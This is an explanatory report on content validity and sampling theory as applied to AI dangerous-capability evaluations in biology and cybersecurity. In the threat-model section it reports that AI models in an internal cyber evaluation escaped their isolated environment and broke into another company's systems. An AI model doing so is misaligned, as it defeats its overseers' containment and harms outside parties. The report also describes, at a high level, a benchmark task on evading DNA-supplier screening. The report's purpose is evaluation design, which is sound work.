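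States tended to leave out the objectives that required the most reasoning and to test routine calculation or ask simple reading questions instead. In one state's mathematics tests, the reviewers made 33 judgments about whether the items for a standard were challenging enough. They judged the level appropriate in 7 cases and too low in 17, and the other 9 had too few items to judge, or none. Yet the same state's individual items had scored well for both content and thinking.

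These tests are more than twenty years old, so the numbers are weak evidence about state tests today. But the quadratics example is plausible, because the tests' developers worked from published standards and wrote relevant items but still missed large and important parts of the domain.

Range scores also depend on how finely a state divides its objectives. Suppose a test covers four of eight objectives, and the state splits one of the uncovered objectives into three. The score falls from 0.50 to 0.40, although the test hasn't changed. Rothman and colleagues suspected that overly detailed standards could explain some of the low scores. When standards are vague, reviewers can't tell whether an item fits, which is probably why one state's English items got mostly middling ratings.

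### Comparing the test and the standards cell by cell

The education researcher Andrew Porter avoided some of these problems by putting both the standards and the test into the same grid. Analysts place each objective and each item in a cell for its topic and cognitive level, then calculate the proportion of the standards, x, and of the test, y, that falls in each cell. Porter's *alignment index* is:

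1 − ½ Σ |x − y|

The index is 1 if the two sets of proportions are identical and 0 if they have no cells in common. The algebra blueprint gives linear equations 35%, functions 25%, quadratics 25% and exponents 15%. If the finished test has 50% on linear equations and nothing on exponents, with the other two unchanged, the differences are 0.15, 0, 0 and 0.15. They add up to 0.30, and half of that is subtracted from 1, so the index is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85.

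A score of 0.85 sounds high for a test that leaves out a whole strand. A test with 20% on linear equations and 30% on exponents would also get 0.85, although it covers everything. The index measures only the total size of the mismatch, so developers have to look at the individual cells to see whether anything is missing.

With a finer grid, the values for real tests are much lower. *Common Core Standards* (Porter, McMaken and colleagues, 2010) used a grid of 217 mathematics topics by five cognitive levels, or 1,085 cells. It cites earlier results showing an average match between a state's mathematics test and its own standards of 0.30 in fourth grade and 0.26 in eighth grade. For English, the averages were 0.19 and 0.18. A state's test matched another state's standards almost as well as its own.

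The low values are partly a result of the method, because a short test can't score well on a fine grid. If standards are spread evenly over 100 cells and a 40-item test has one item in each of 40 cells, every item is relevant, but the index is only 0.40 because 60 cells are empty. When Porter and colleagues combined several grades, which gave them more items to fill the cells, the average for mathematics rose to 0.43. The method doesn't explain the more worrying result, which is how closely the tests matched other states' standards.

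Porter set no minimum value for the index. *Estimating Critical Values for Strength of Alignment Among Curriculum, Assessments, and Instruction* (2011) used simulations to estimate which values would be unlikely to occur by chance, and *Refining Methods for Estimating Critical Values for an Alignment Index* (2013) extended that approach because it had several limitations. As with Lawshe's ratio, a test can score better than chance and still fall far short of covering the domain.

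### Hiding the blueprint from the experts

In most of these methods, the experts see what the developers intended each item to measure. An expert who reads "Objective: find the perimeter of rectangles" beside an item about a rectangle will probably agree that the two match. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond warn that a wish to please the researchers may lead experts to rate items too favorably without realizing it.

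Sireci and other researchers have tried showing the experts only the items, two at a time, and asking them to rate how similar the two are in the knowledge and skills they measure. A statistical method, *multidimensional scaling*, turns the ratings into a map where items the experts found similar are close together. If the blueprint describes the test well, the quadratics items should form one cluster and the functions items another, and items at different cognitive levels should be apart.

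This check is harder to pass because the experts have to find the blueprint's structure without knowing that it exists. Suppose a developer has labeled ten items "analysis", but solving them takes the same steps as solving the "application" items. Experts who see the labels might accept them, but experts who see only the items will probably rate the two groups as similar, and the groups will overlap on the map. Good items can also produce a poor result. The experts might, for example, group word problems together and equations together, which is a sensible way to sort algebra items but differs from the blueprint.

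The method also takes a lot of work, since a 40-item test has 780 pairs and a 100-item test has 4,950. Researchers have reduced the work by having experts sort the items into groups or compare only a sample of the pairs. But even a complete set of ratings can't reveal a topic with no items. If the test has nothing on exponents, the other three strands could still form three clusters. The developer needs this method to check the labels and a separate comparison with the standards to look for gaps.

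### Dropping the items that everyone gets right

A test can also lose coverage after the experts have approved it. Developers usually use the tryout results to calculate each item's *discrimination*, how well it separates pupils who do well on the whole test from those who do badly. One simple measure is the percentage of the top half who answer correctly minus the percentage of the bottom half who do.

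An item that nearly everyone gets right can't score well on this measure. If 95% of a class answers correctly, the 5% who don't make up at most a tenth of the bottom half, so the top and bottom halves can't differ by more than 10 percentage points. A developer who keeps only items with a difference of at least 30 points will reject every item that more than 85% of pupils get right, even if its content is important.

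Pupils often get an item right because their teachers taught the material well. Suppose the algebra test has 14 items on linear equations, and nearly every pupil can do 8 of them. If the developer replaces those 8 with quadratics items that separate the pupils better, linear equations drop from 35% of the test to 15%. Every item is still relevant, and the test may now rank pupils better, but it is worse at showing how much algebra they know because it leaves out much of what they learned.

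Chatterji includes an unbalanced set of items among the dangers of building tests mainly from statistics, and recommends defining the domain first and using the statistics afterward. Developers can protect coverage by comparing items only with others in the same blueprint cell. If pupils have mastered everything in a cell, none of its items will discriminate well, but the developer still has to keep some of them.

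### How much the experts' agreement is worth

Even when the developers preserve coverage, their evidence for it comes mostly from expert judgment, and a panel's average can hide disagreement. In Webb's method, two panelists might each find six items on quadratics but agree on only three. The average is still six, so the test meets the minimum. Webb, Herman and Webb (2006), in *Alignment of mathematics state-level standards and assessments*, found that accounting for such disagreements changed the conclusions and made the alignment look weaker.

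More agreement among panelists isn't always better evidence that items represent the standards. Panelists are trained to apply the same definitions in the same way, and Achieve's panels have to reach consensus. Ten teachers who learned algebra from similar textbooks and practiced on the same sample items may all overlook the same topic and still agree in their ratings. Achieve tried to reduce this risk by mixing classroom teachers, curriculum specialists and subject experts. WestEd, an education research organization, reports that AI tools already make preliminary matches between sets of standards, and expects them eventually to match items to levels of demand. Such tools may not reduce this risk much, at least if developers train them on earlier panels' decisions.

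The cut-offs are largely a matter of convenience. Center for Assessment's *Alignment Turns 25 This Year* (2019) quotes Webb's 2007 statement that the acceptable levels exist for "primarily pragmatic reasons". It describes three hypothetical science tests that are 65%, 75% and 85% aligned with their standards, and raises the question of which is good enough and what conclusions each would support. Nobody has a general answer. A gap in alignment that hardly matters when a teacher is deciding what to review next week could be unacceptable on a test that decides who graduates.

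Developers who check their own tests also have an obvious interest in the result. Rothman and colleagues describe the usual proof of alignment as a table in which the developer ticks a cell if at least one item measures that standard. Such a table can hide a serious imbalance. They also found errors in the developers' records, which they illustrate with an item about where in a school to find a representative sample of students to interview. The item is listed as testing use of the standard normal distribution, but it is plainly about sampling. On some tests, a substantial portion of the items were mismatched in this way.

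States therefore typically hire an outside firm to study alignment, according to ASCD's *An Unintentional Deception*. That helps, but the state still chooses the firm, pays it and may control who sees the results. Achieve had reviewed tests in more than ten states by 2002, but its reports to the states were confidential, and Rothman and colleagues could use data from only five.

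## What can a sample of items show about the whole domain?

Even a test that satisfies every expert contains only a few of the possible items in its domain. If a pupil gets 28 of the algebra test's 40 items right, the school would still like to know how the pupil would do on the rest of the domain. In *domain-sampling theory*, testers treat the items on a test as a sample of all the items in the domain, much as a pollster treats 1,000 voters as a sample of the electorate, and they use the same mathematics.

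### Drawing items at random

The theory fits best where someone has a rule that generates the whole domain. Hively's item form "If _x + _ = _, then x = ?" generates 6,859 equations. A pupil's *domain score* is the proportion of these that the pupil would solve if a teacher set them all. If a computer draws 40 of them at random, the proportion the pupil solves is an unbiased estimate of the domain score. It will be too high on some draws and too low on others, but right on average. The typical size of the error is the *standard error*:

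√(π(1 − π)/n)

Here π is the domain score and n is the number of items. For a pupil who would solve 70% of the equations, the standard error on a 40-item test is √(0.7 × 0.3/40) = 0.072, or about 7 percentage points. With 10 items it is about 14 points, and with 160 it is under 4, so a tester needs four times as many items to halve the error. The size of the domain hardly matters, since 40 items give nearly the same accuracy for 6,859 equations as for six million.

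A pupil who solves 28 of the 40 therefore has a domain score between about 56% and 84%, with 95% confidence. Linn, in *Issues of Validity for Criterion-Referenced Measures*, accepts that inference, but only as an estimate of how many items the pupil would answer correctly if given the whole domain under identical conditions. It doesn't show how many the pupil knows how to answer, or that a pupil with a low score would benefit from remedial lessons. The estimate also applies only to the conditions of the test, since the same pupil might do much better with a calculator or another half hour.

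### What the blueprint adds

Drawing all 40 items from one pool leaves the mix of topics to chance. Pollsters avoid a similar problem by *stratifying*, or dividing the population into groups and sampling each one separately. A blueprint lets testers do the same with items.

Suppose a pupil can do 90% of the items on linear equations, 80% of those on functions, 40% on quadratics and 60% on exponents. With the blueprint's weights of 35%, 25%, 25% and 15%, the pupil's domain score is 70.5%. If a computer draws 40 items at random from the whole pool, the standard error is 7.2 points. If it draws 14, 10, 10 and 6 items from the four strands, the standard error falls to 6.5 points, because the test can no longer include, say, 15 quadratics items by chance. Without the blueprint, the test would need about 50 items to be as accurate.

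How much stratifying helps depends on the pupil. It makes no difference for a pupil who is equally good at every strand, but it removes the error for one who can do everything except quadratics, because that pupil will score 30 out of 40 on every test that follows the blueprint.

The blueprint can also guarantee that a small topic gets an item. Without one, a topic that makes up 5% of the domain would be missing from about 13% of 40-item tests drawn at random, and from about 60% of 10-item tests. But a test long enough to measure algebra as a whole can still be far too short to measure each part of it. One item is very little evidence about a topic, and even the ten items on quadratics give a standard error of about 15 points for that strand.

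### No successes in 60 tasks

The formula for the standard error fails when an examinee gets every sampled item wrong. The estimated domain score and its estimated standard error are then both zero, but a sample of any size leaves some uncertainty about the domain score.

Suppose a tester draws 60 tasks at random from a defined domain of cyberattack tasks, and an AI model fails all of them. The tester can calculate how high the model's success rate across the whole domain could be before 60 failures would be surprising. If that rate is p, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which is 55% when p is 1% and 0.2% when p is 10%. The chance is 5% when p is about 4.9%, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 5%. For large samples with no successes, dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives nearly the same bound.

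| Tasks drawn at random, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The bound applies to the average over the whole domain, which can hide a strength in one part of it. A model that could do every task in 4% of the domain and none elsewhere would still fail all 60 sampled tasks about 9% of the time. Stratifying guarantees some tasks from that part, but probably not many. If the model failed all 60 tasks, ten from each of six equal parts of the domain, the tester could still put its average success rate at no more than 5%, but the bound for any single part would be 26%.

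The calculation also requires 60 independent draws. If the tester drew six tasks and wrote ten close variants of each, the model might pass all ten variants of a task or fail all ten. The evidence would then be closer to six draws, for which the upper bound is 39%.

Finally, the bound doesn't cover tasks that could not have been drawn. If the tester's list of cyberattack tasks left out industrial control systems, the model's failures on tasks from that list would not show whether it could attack a power station. Drawing 6,000 more tasks from the same list wouldn't help.

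### When the result depends on the task

A pupil may miss an item because it is hard for everyone or because this pupil in particular finds it hard. Testers often want to separate these two effects, but the standard error for a single pupil combines them. *Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, separates them by comparing many examinees on the same tasks.

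Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, quote Cronbach's recollection that test theorists began to write generally about sampling items, as well as people, only after Frederic Lord described *randomly parallel* tests in 1955. Such tests are separate random draws of items from the same domain, so one may be harder than another. In generalizability theory, an examinee's *universe score* is the average score they would get over all such tests. Lee and Harris stress that somebody has to decide what counts as another test. It could have only new items, or also a new rater and a different day, and each choice defines a different universe score.

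In *Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (1992) considers an exam in which several raters mark several essays, and splits the variation in scores into seven parts called *variance components*. One is for differences between people, one for the difficulty of the essay prompts, and one for the severity of the raters. The other four are for *interactions*, in which the effect of one thing depends on another. A person-by-task interaction occurs when Ana does better than Ben on one task but worse on the next, even if their averages are the same.

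Testers then compare the variation between people with the variation due to error. In a worked example with three tasks and two raters, NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025) gives a variance of 0.25 between people and an error variance of 0.09, so the *generalizability coefficient* is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74. A coefficient of 1 would mean no error. The 0.09 is the error in ranking people, which excludes the difficulty of the tasks because everyone took the same ones. If the tester wants to know how well each person can do the work, a set of tasks that happens to be easy also causes error, so the error variance rises to 0.12 and the coefficient falls to 0.68. Capability thresholds are about levels of ability, so the second kind of coefficient is the relevant one.

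### Few tasks and unstable scores

In the early 1990s several American states were replacing multiple-choice questions with *performance assessments*, in which pupils did practical tasks such as running an experiment. These tasks looked more like real work but took much longer, so each pupil could do only a few. In *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993) used generalizability theory to find out how far scores on a few tasks could be trusted.

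Shavelson and colleagues analyzed three sets of data from schools. In one, fifth and sixth graders tested which paper towel soaked up the most water and what surroundings sow bugs prefer. In another, sixth graders did mathematics tasks, such as choosing the dimensions of a dog run with an area of 24 square yards. In the third, from a statewide science assessment in California, pupils moved between five stations for tasks such as identifying a rock or finding out why fish were dying in a lake. Shavelson and colleagues compared these with data from the armed forces, for which retired noncommissioned officers had watched Navy machinist's mates work in a ship's engine room and Marine riflemen do 35 tasks, including giving CPR and setting up a helicopter landing zone.

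The table shows how much of the variation came from the person-by-task interaction, the coefficient for ranking people on one task scored by one rater, and the number of tasks needed to raise that coefficient to about 0.80, a common target.

| Data | People | Person-by-task share of variation | Coefficient for one task | Tasks needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 50 | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
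| School mathematics | 105 | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California science | 120 | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 26 | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine riflemen | 150 | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

If the coefficient for one task is ρ, the coefficient for n tasks is nρ/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). For the mathematics data, 15 tasks give (15 × 0.21)/(1 + 14 × 0.21) = 0.80. (The Marine figures are slightly inconsistent, since a coefficient of 0.12 implies about 29 tasks to reach 0.80.) In the California data, where the coefficient for one task was 0.29, a tester would need about ten tasks to measure the level of a pupil's ability with a coefficient of 0.80, which would take two and a half hours at 15 minutes per task.

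In all five, adding tasks would have helped a lot, but adding a second rater would have made little difference because trained raters gave much the same marks.

Some of these estimates are rough, because the school science figures come from two tasks, the mathematics figures from three, and the sailors' figures from only 26 people. The Marine data are the most extensive, with 150 people and 35 tasks, and they have the lowest coefficient of the five. The consistency across such different kinds of work is reassuring.

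Defenders of performance assessment replied that the tasks weren't similar enough to one another. Shavelson and colleagues answered that more similar tasks would be less representative of the domain. They had also found large person-by-task interactions among nearly identical tasks, such as working out what was inside each of six electrical "mystery boxes".

The size of the interaction may depend on how open-ended the tasks are. Shavelson and colleagues suggest this as one reason the share was 82% in one set of science data and 48% in the other. The California tasks told pupils which steps to follow, but the towel and bug experiments didn't. The two datasets also came from different pupils, so this is only a guess.

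Part of the interaction was instability over time. When 26 pupils did the towel and bug tasks in May and again in October, 59% of the variation came from pupils doing better on one task in one month and on the other task in the other month, and only 32% came from pupils being consistently better at one of the tasks. Most studies give each task once and can't tell these apart. After Cronbach and others had pointed this out, the same researchers reanalysed their data in *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* and concluded that both effects were large. Stratifying the tasks would reduce only the consistent part. Testers of AI models have an advantage here because they can run the same task many times without the model remembering the last attempt.

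A dangerous-capability suite made of a few long tasks has the same structure as these assessments. If models' performance varied from task to task as much as the pupils' did in mathematics, a suite of five tasks would have a coefficient of only 0.57. Evaluators would have to test models to find out whether it varies that much. But the pupils' results do show that a realistic task and a careful grader aren't enough to make a score dependable.

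### Nobody drew these items

All of these calculations assume that the items were sampled from an indefinitely large set, which is almost never true. Brennan's equations assume an infinite supply of essay prompts and raters. *Generalizability theory and example* points out that Shavelson and colleagues treated California's five science tasks as a sample from such a set. But nobody had such a set, and the people who ran the assessment simply thought of five tasks and developed them.

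The psychologist Jane Loevinger objected in the 1960s that choosing test items isn't sampling at all. She argued that a group of things is a population only if there is some way in principle to list its members, even if the list would never end. All the voters in a country could be listed, but nobody has a principle that would generate every possible intelligence-test item, so it makes no sense to call the items on an intelligence test a sample of them.

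In *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, McDonald (2003) thinks that testers need the idea of a domain, but agrees that writing items is unlike sampling them from one. He suspects that writers usually produce their best items first, and that later items are weaker, belong less clearly to the domain, and start to form groups of their own. Writers sometimes run out of items altogether. A test on the keys of Beethoven's symphonies has only nine possible items, so it is absurd to treat the supply as infinite, although McDonald allows that the 104 items available for Haydn's symphonies might be enough to treat it that way.

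If writers favor certain kinds of items, a longer test doesn't remove the resulting bias. Suppose a pupil can do 70% of the domain but 80% of the kind of items that one team likes to write. On a 40-item test, the team's preferences add 10 points to the pupil's expected score, and the standard error is about 6 points. On a 1,000-item test, the standard error falls to about 1 point, so the score looks very precise, but it is still 10 points too high on average.

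Reliability statistics won't reveal this. Lee and Harris note that reliability estimates rarely account for systematic influences from outside the construct. The estimates can also leave out ordinary sources of error. A developer who tests people on a single day and calculates how consistent their answers are across items can't tell how scores would change on another day, and will probably overstate reliability.

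### From the items to the person

According to Linn, the industrial psychologist Robert Guion wrote in 1977 that people judged content validity "too swiftly, glibly, and easily", and so accepted tests they would otherwise have rejected. Guion proposed five minimum conditions. The domain must consist of behavior whose meaning is generally accepted, its definition must be unambiguous, and it must be relevant to the purpose of the test. Qualified judges must agree that the test samples the domain adequately, and the scores must be reliable.

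Experts who compare items with a blueprint can check only some of these conditions. Estimating reliability requires people's answers to the items. Linn adds that the conditions about meaning and relevance also go beyond content, because they depend on constructs or on outcomes outside the test.

Messick doubted that content evidence could support an inference about a person, since experts judge the items and the inference is about the answers. He would call their findings "content relevance" or "content representativeness", but not validity. Fitzpatrick, in *The Meaning of Content Validity*, reviewed how specialists had defined the phrase and concluded that they should drop it. Hambleton and colleagues, whom Linn quotes, give the example of a school that mistakenly gives pupils far too little time. The items are as relevant and representative as before, but the scores no longer support the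 same conclusions.

Messick also pointed out that calling a poor result an "inability" assumes a cause. A pupil who misspelled 15 of 20 words may be unable to spell them, but may also have been bored or not have heard the teacher. Content evidence can't show which explanation is right. For the same reason, a model's failure on all 60 tasks doesn't establish that it can't do them.

### Treating written items as a sample

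Cronbach thought testers could sometimes treat items as a sample of the domain, even though people write them. As Fitzpatrick reports, he held that if the domain is clearly defined and experts judge that the items represent it well, testers may take the answers as a fair indication of how people would do on the rest of it. Cronbach and colleagues advised confirming this with data, because experts can be wrong about what is representative.

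Cronbach also proposed a check in which two teams separately build a test from the same specifications. If people get equivalent results on both tests, it matters little which team wrote the items. Linn recommended the experiment because testers knew very little about how well their tables of specifications worked. It requires many examinees because one pupil's scores on two 40-item tests could easily differ by 10 points by chance. It also can't reveal a fault in the specifications. If the specifications don't mention graphing, both teams may leave it out, and the two tests could still give equivalent results.

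McDonald's defense relies on every item in the domain measuring the same single attribute, in which case the choice of items matters much less. Testers can examine whether the answers fit a model with one underlying attribute and, if they do, calculate a coefficient called *omega*. Under that model, omega is the squared correlation between scores on the written items and scores on the whole domain, even if the written items aren't representative. But testers must assume that the unwritten items measure that attribute too, because they can check only items that exist. McDonald therefore asks them to justify, for each use, the claim that a large enough domain exists. The person-by-task interactions in the performance assessments suggest that this claim would often be hard to justify for practical work.

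Kane's method in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990) requires a developer who wants to generalize from 40 items to all of algebra to state and defend that step. If the developer's premise is that the items are like a random sample, critics can raise specific objections, such as that the writers avoided problems with messy numbers. The developer can then look for evidence on that point. An objection that no item is ever truly drawn at random applies equally to every test and gives the developer nothing to look for.

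*Test Scores as Samples*, a chapter in the book *Frontiers of Test Validity Theory*, argues that generalizing from a score to a domain depends on causal relationships that testers usually leave unstated. If a pupil solves 28 equations by understanding algebra, the same understanding will help with the next 28. But memorizing a leaked answer sheet won't help with those, however well the first 28 represent the domain.

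Loevinger's objection does not apply to the 6,859 equations, because anyone can list them all. A tester who draws from that list can use the standard error and the zero-successes bound directly. For items that people wrote, Cronbach and Kane justify a weaker conclusion, and only after some checking. The standard error and the bound then apply to the items that similar writers would produce from the same specifications, and the developer needs a separate argument that those items resemble the domain.

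So if an AI company's staff write 60 cyberattack tasks and its model fails them all, the 5% bound applies to the tasks the same staff would go on writing, provided the 60 behave like independent draws from those. It doesn't automatically apply to cyberattack tasks in general. The company could partly test whether it extends that far by giving its specifications to a second team that hasn't seen the tasks and asking for 60 more. If the model completed ten of the new tasks, the company would have strong evidence that the 5% bound was specific to the kind of tasks the first team writes.

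## How are dangerous-capability suites built from threat models?

The specifications for an algebra test come from the curriculum. There is no published curriculum for harmful acts such as attacking a power station, so developers start from the harm and work back to the abilities someone would need to cause it.

### From a harm to a task

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), from Pattern Labs, a company that builds cybersecurity evaluations, gives a worked example of getting from a threat model to a suite. An official must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system. The official worries that it could help software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure, but cares only about the next year and one country. If that country has no nuclear plants, the official can rule out attacks on nuclear plants. This step closely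 resembles one in achievement testing, where test developers should say how people will use the scores before they defend any interpretation of them.

The official in the example has already chosen the harm, while AI companies mostly choose from a short list. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body, names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and autonomous AI research. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people or undermine their control of it.

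Choosing which harms to test for is the counterpart of choosing the subject of an achievement test. A harm that isn't on the list gets no suite, however good the other suites are. Companies do little to look for missing harms. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' published policies on 65 criteria, and most scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

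The next step is to describe the actors and their routes. Gekker and colleagues narrow their example to insiders, developers who already work at the infrastructure site. These developers can program and know the site, so there is little point in testing whether a model can teach them either or help them research the target from outside. They lack the ability to move between systems inside the network while still running malicious code, so Gekker and colleagues choose that as the capability to test. If the attacker were an outsider, help with researching the target would also be worth testing.

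The nearest counterpart to a threat model in testing is the practice analysis behind a licensing examination, but a practice analysis describes one job, while a threat model may have to cover several kinds of people with very different resources. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 commentary, points out that a model can explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges. The explanation is of little use to most people but possibly very useful to a state that already has a nuclear industry.

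The actor in a threat model can also be the AI model itself. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

Developers then look for the steps that hold actors back. Gekker and colleagues recommend testing capabilities that remove a bottleneck, deal with the hardest part of the work, or let an attacker operate on a much larger scale. Achievement testing has no real counterpart to this step. A teacher gives linear equations 14 items because they took up 35% of the lessons, whether or not that topic held pupils back.

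Developers then keep the steps that AI might make easier. This selection also has no counterpart in achievement testing, although it slightly resembles dropping the items that every pupil gets right. It makes sense when the aim is to measure what AI adds, since a language model can't supply fissile material. But developers have to guess what the next model will be able to do, and they may write no tasks for a step that looks out of reach today.

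The developer can now write items, usually *proxy tasks*, which are safe tasks that seem to need the same ability as the dangerous one. An algebra teacher can test whether pupils can solve quadratics by setting some, but a biosecurity evaluator can't set the real task, and even writing down the correct answer could help an attacker. Every conclusion from a proxy therefore depends on the further claim that success on the safe task predicts success on the dangerous one.

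The last element is the capability threshold, which corresponds to a passing score. In the example, a system crosses the threshold if it can generate code that moves through the network and does damage 10% of the time against the security products that the country's infrastructure has to use. To rule out a 10% success rate with 95% confidence, a tester would need 29 independent attempts with no successes, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. Gekker and colleagues want everyone to agree on the threshold during design to avoid arguments about it after the results are in.

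Real thresholds are often vaguer. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers may set a threshold at the performance of human experts, calibrate it against realistic simulations, or rely on expert judgment with a safety margin.

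### Biology: questions, troubleshooting and tasks

The Frontier Model Forum also divides the making of a biological threat into six stages: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplification. These could serve as the rows of a blueprint. When the Forum published the list, it said one of its next steps was to map specific threat models onto its categories to find gaps in the evaluations.

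In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to put questions in most of the rows. The benchmark, whose name stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 4,157 multiple-choice questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. The public version has 3,668, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). Academics and consultants first wrote a threat model for each field, then wrote questions that an attacker might run into while developing a weapon. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question.

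The biology threat model starts with planning an attack, moves through a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning, and ends with release. Li and colleagues concentrated on agents that spread from person to person because they expected these to account for most of the new risk.

To make the questions safe, Li and colleagues wrote them about one of three things: a *precursor*, meaning research that comes before the dangerous knowledge; a *neighbor*, a topic close to the boundary of what is sensitive; or a *component*, one part of what a weapon needs. Experts flagged questions that went too far, two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the set against export controls. Li and colleagues also deliberately left out the release of pandemic agents, except where it came up in questions about past weapons programs and attacks.

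Li and colleagues had one way to check the proxies, which was to privately test two models on the 122 biology questions that the experts had removed as too sensitive. Both models scored about as well on the removed questions as on the public ones, before and after training that made them much worse at the public ones. This is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for the removed ones, but weaker evidence about what an attacker would need to know, because the same project produced both sets from the same threat model.

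The Virology Capabilities Test covers less of the route in more depth. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting. They chose topics that could matter for misuse but excluded explicitly hazardous material. Most of this content belongs to what the Forum calls the build stage. A model could know a great deal about the history of biological weapons and still be unable to help someone troubleshoot a failing cell culture.

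The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives results for only 107 of the questions, because the other 172 need images, and warns against treating the score as a result for the whole test. The warning is justified because leaving out 62% of the items for a technical reason changes the blueprint, and using a picture to work out what went wrong may well be part of troubleshooting.

A newer set, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, starts from pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. Its July 2026 release has 100 text-only questions on topics such as virus isolation and tissue culture. The choice of pathogens ties the questions more closely to the threat, but they still cover much the same part of the route. A full blueprint would need a table of pathogens by stages.

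*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI agent (a model that can use software tools) practical tasks instead of questions, and a program checks what the agent produces. The suite has three tasks: designing DNA fragments that will join into a longer sequence, disguising fragments from DNA suppliers' screening, and programming a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. Each is a step on one possible route to a hazardous DNA sequence.

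SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* says the organization chose these steps because they are technically challenging, objectively scorable, and illustrative of how AI capabilities are developing. Whether a task can be scored objectively has nothing to do with danger, but this criterion affects the suite's content a lot. A program can easily check code, so the three tasks are largely ones an agent can do by writing code. Liu and colleagues call this the most important limitation of the suite's coverage. They list other relevant abilities, including purchasing materials, which is much harder to grade automatically.

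The format also affects any threshold based on human experts. Liu and colleagues paid biologists, most of them presumably used to ordinary laboratory software, to do the same tasks in Python. The biologists averaged 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1. Every model beat the median expert wherever it had a score, so all of these models would cross a threshold set at the median. But some experts made programming mistakes, and Liu and colleagues say an expert would more naturally use a dedicated design tool for the first task. This is Messick's irrelevant difficulty, except that here it lowers the human score and so makes the threshold too easy for a model to cross.

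Three of the eight models refused every attempt at the screening task, so Liu and colleagues report no score for them. A developer who counted the refusals as failures would be concluding that the models couldn't do the task without having measured whether they could.

The biology suites also differ in how much they sample. WMDP has hundreds of short questions on some topics, while ABC-Bench has three tasks with at most ten variations each. Because the variations are small changes to the same task, the results are closer to three samples from the domain than to thirty.

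### Cyberattack: starting from recorded cases

Cyberattacks are frequent and leave records, so developers can base their threat models on what attackers do. For the Google DeepMind paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with databases of major incidents. From these they chose seven typical attacks, including phishing, malware and denial of service, based on how common each attack was, how much damage it could do, and how much AI might help. The first two criteria resemble the frequency and importance ratings in a practice analysis.

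Rodriguez and colleagues divided attacks into seven phases, from *reconnaissance* (gathering information about the target) to *actions on objectives*, such as stealing data. They asked ten of Google's security experts to estimate the resources needed to repeat each phase of 13 famous attacks, assuming that a Google security specialist of median skill did the work without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the resources for the whole attack.

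By that rule, *weaponization*, or preparing the means of attack, was a bottleneck in nine cases and reconnaissance in seven. The table compares the average costs with the number of WMDP questions on roughly the same stages, leaving out questions on background knowledge.

| Stage | Average share of attack cost | Share of WMDP questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 1% |
| Weaponization (in WMDP, also finding vulnerabilities) | 36% | 75% |
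| Delivery and exploitation | 18% | 14% |
| Everything after the break-in | 27% | 9% |

Li and colleagues concentrated on weaponization because they thought it was usually the hardest part, and the Google experts' estimates support that view. But WMDP has only 21 questions on reconnaissance, compared with 1,455 on weaponization and finding vulnerabilities. Cost isn't the only reasonable basis for weights, and some kinds of question may have been easier to write in bulk. A written blueprint would have required someone to justify including so few questions on reconnaissance.

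The 10% rule shares a weakness with range scores in alignment studies, because both depend on how finely the categories are divided. If the experts had split the 19% for reconnaissance equally between research on people and research on computers, each would have fallen below 10%, and an average attack would have had no bottleneck there. The estimates also depend heavily on which attacks are included. Without the 2020 SolarWinds attack, the average share for actions on objectives falls from 17.6% to 11%.

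Rodriguez and colleagues took the suite's 50 challenges from Pattern Labs' private library. In these *capture-the-flag* challenges, a model has to break into a test system and find a hidden piece of text. Each challenge tests at least one bottleneck skill, such as exploiting a vulnerability or avoiding detection. Because the challenges came from an existing library, the suite could include good tasks for a bottleneck only if someone had already written them.

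Rodriguez and colleagues also drew on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' goals and methods based on real observations. They list 32 techniques that the challenges cover, with at least three for each phase and eight for exploitation, and weight them by how common they are in real attacks. This weighted list comes closer to a test blueprint than anything in the biology suites. An outsider can compare it with the catalogue to see what is missing, though neither will include a method that defenders have never observed.

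Taking challenges from public competitions is easier but can bring in irrelevant items. Gekker and colleagues give examples from CSAW, a student-friendly competition often used in AI cyber evaluations, where one challenge is mainly about searching a maze and another about navigating a tree of data. Failing these challenges is little evidence that a model can't carry out cyberattacks. Even a suite of relevant challenges can't include every kind of software vulnerability, so Gekker and colleagues recommend varying the type of vulnerability, the setting and the programming language, and having some tasks overlap so that one lucky or unlucky result matters less.

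### Autonomy: standing in for a research job

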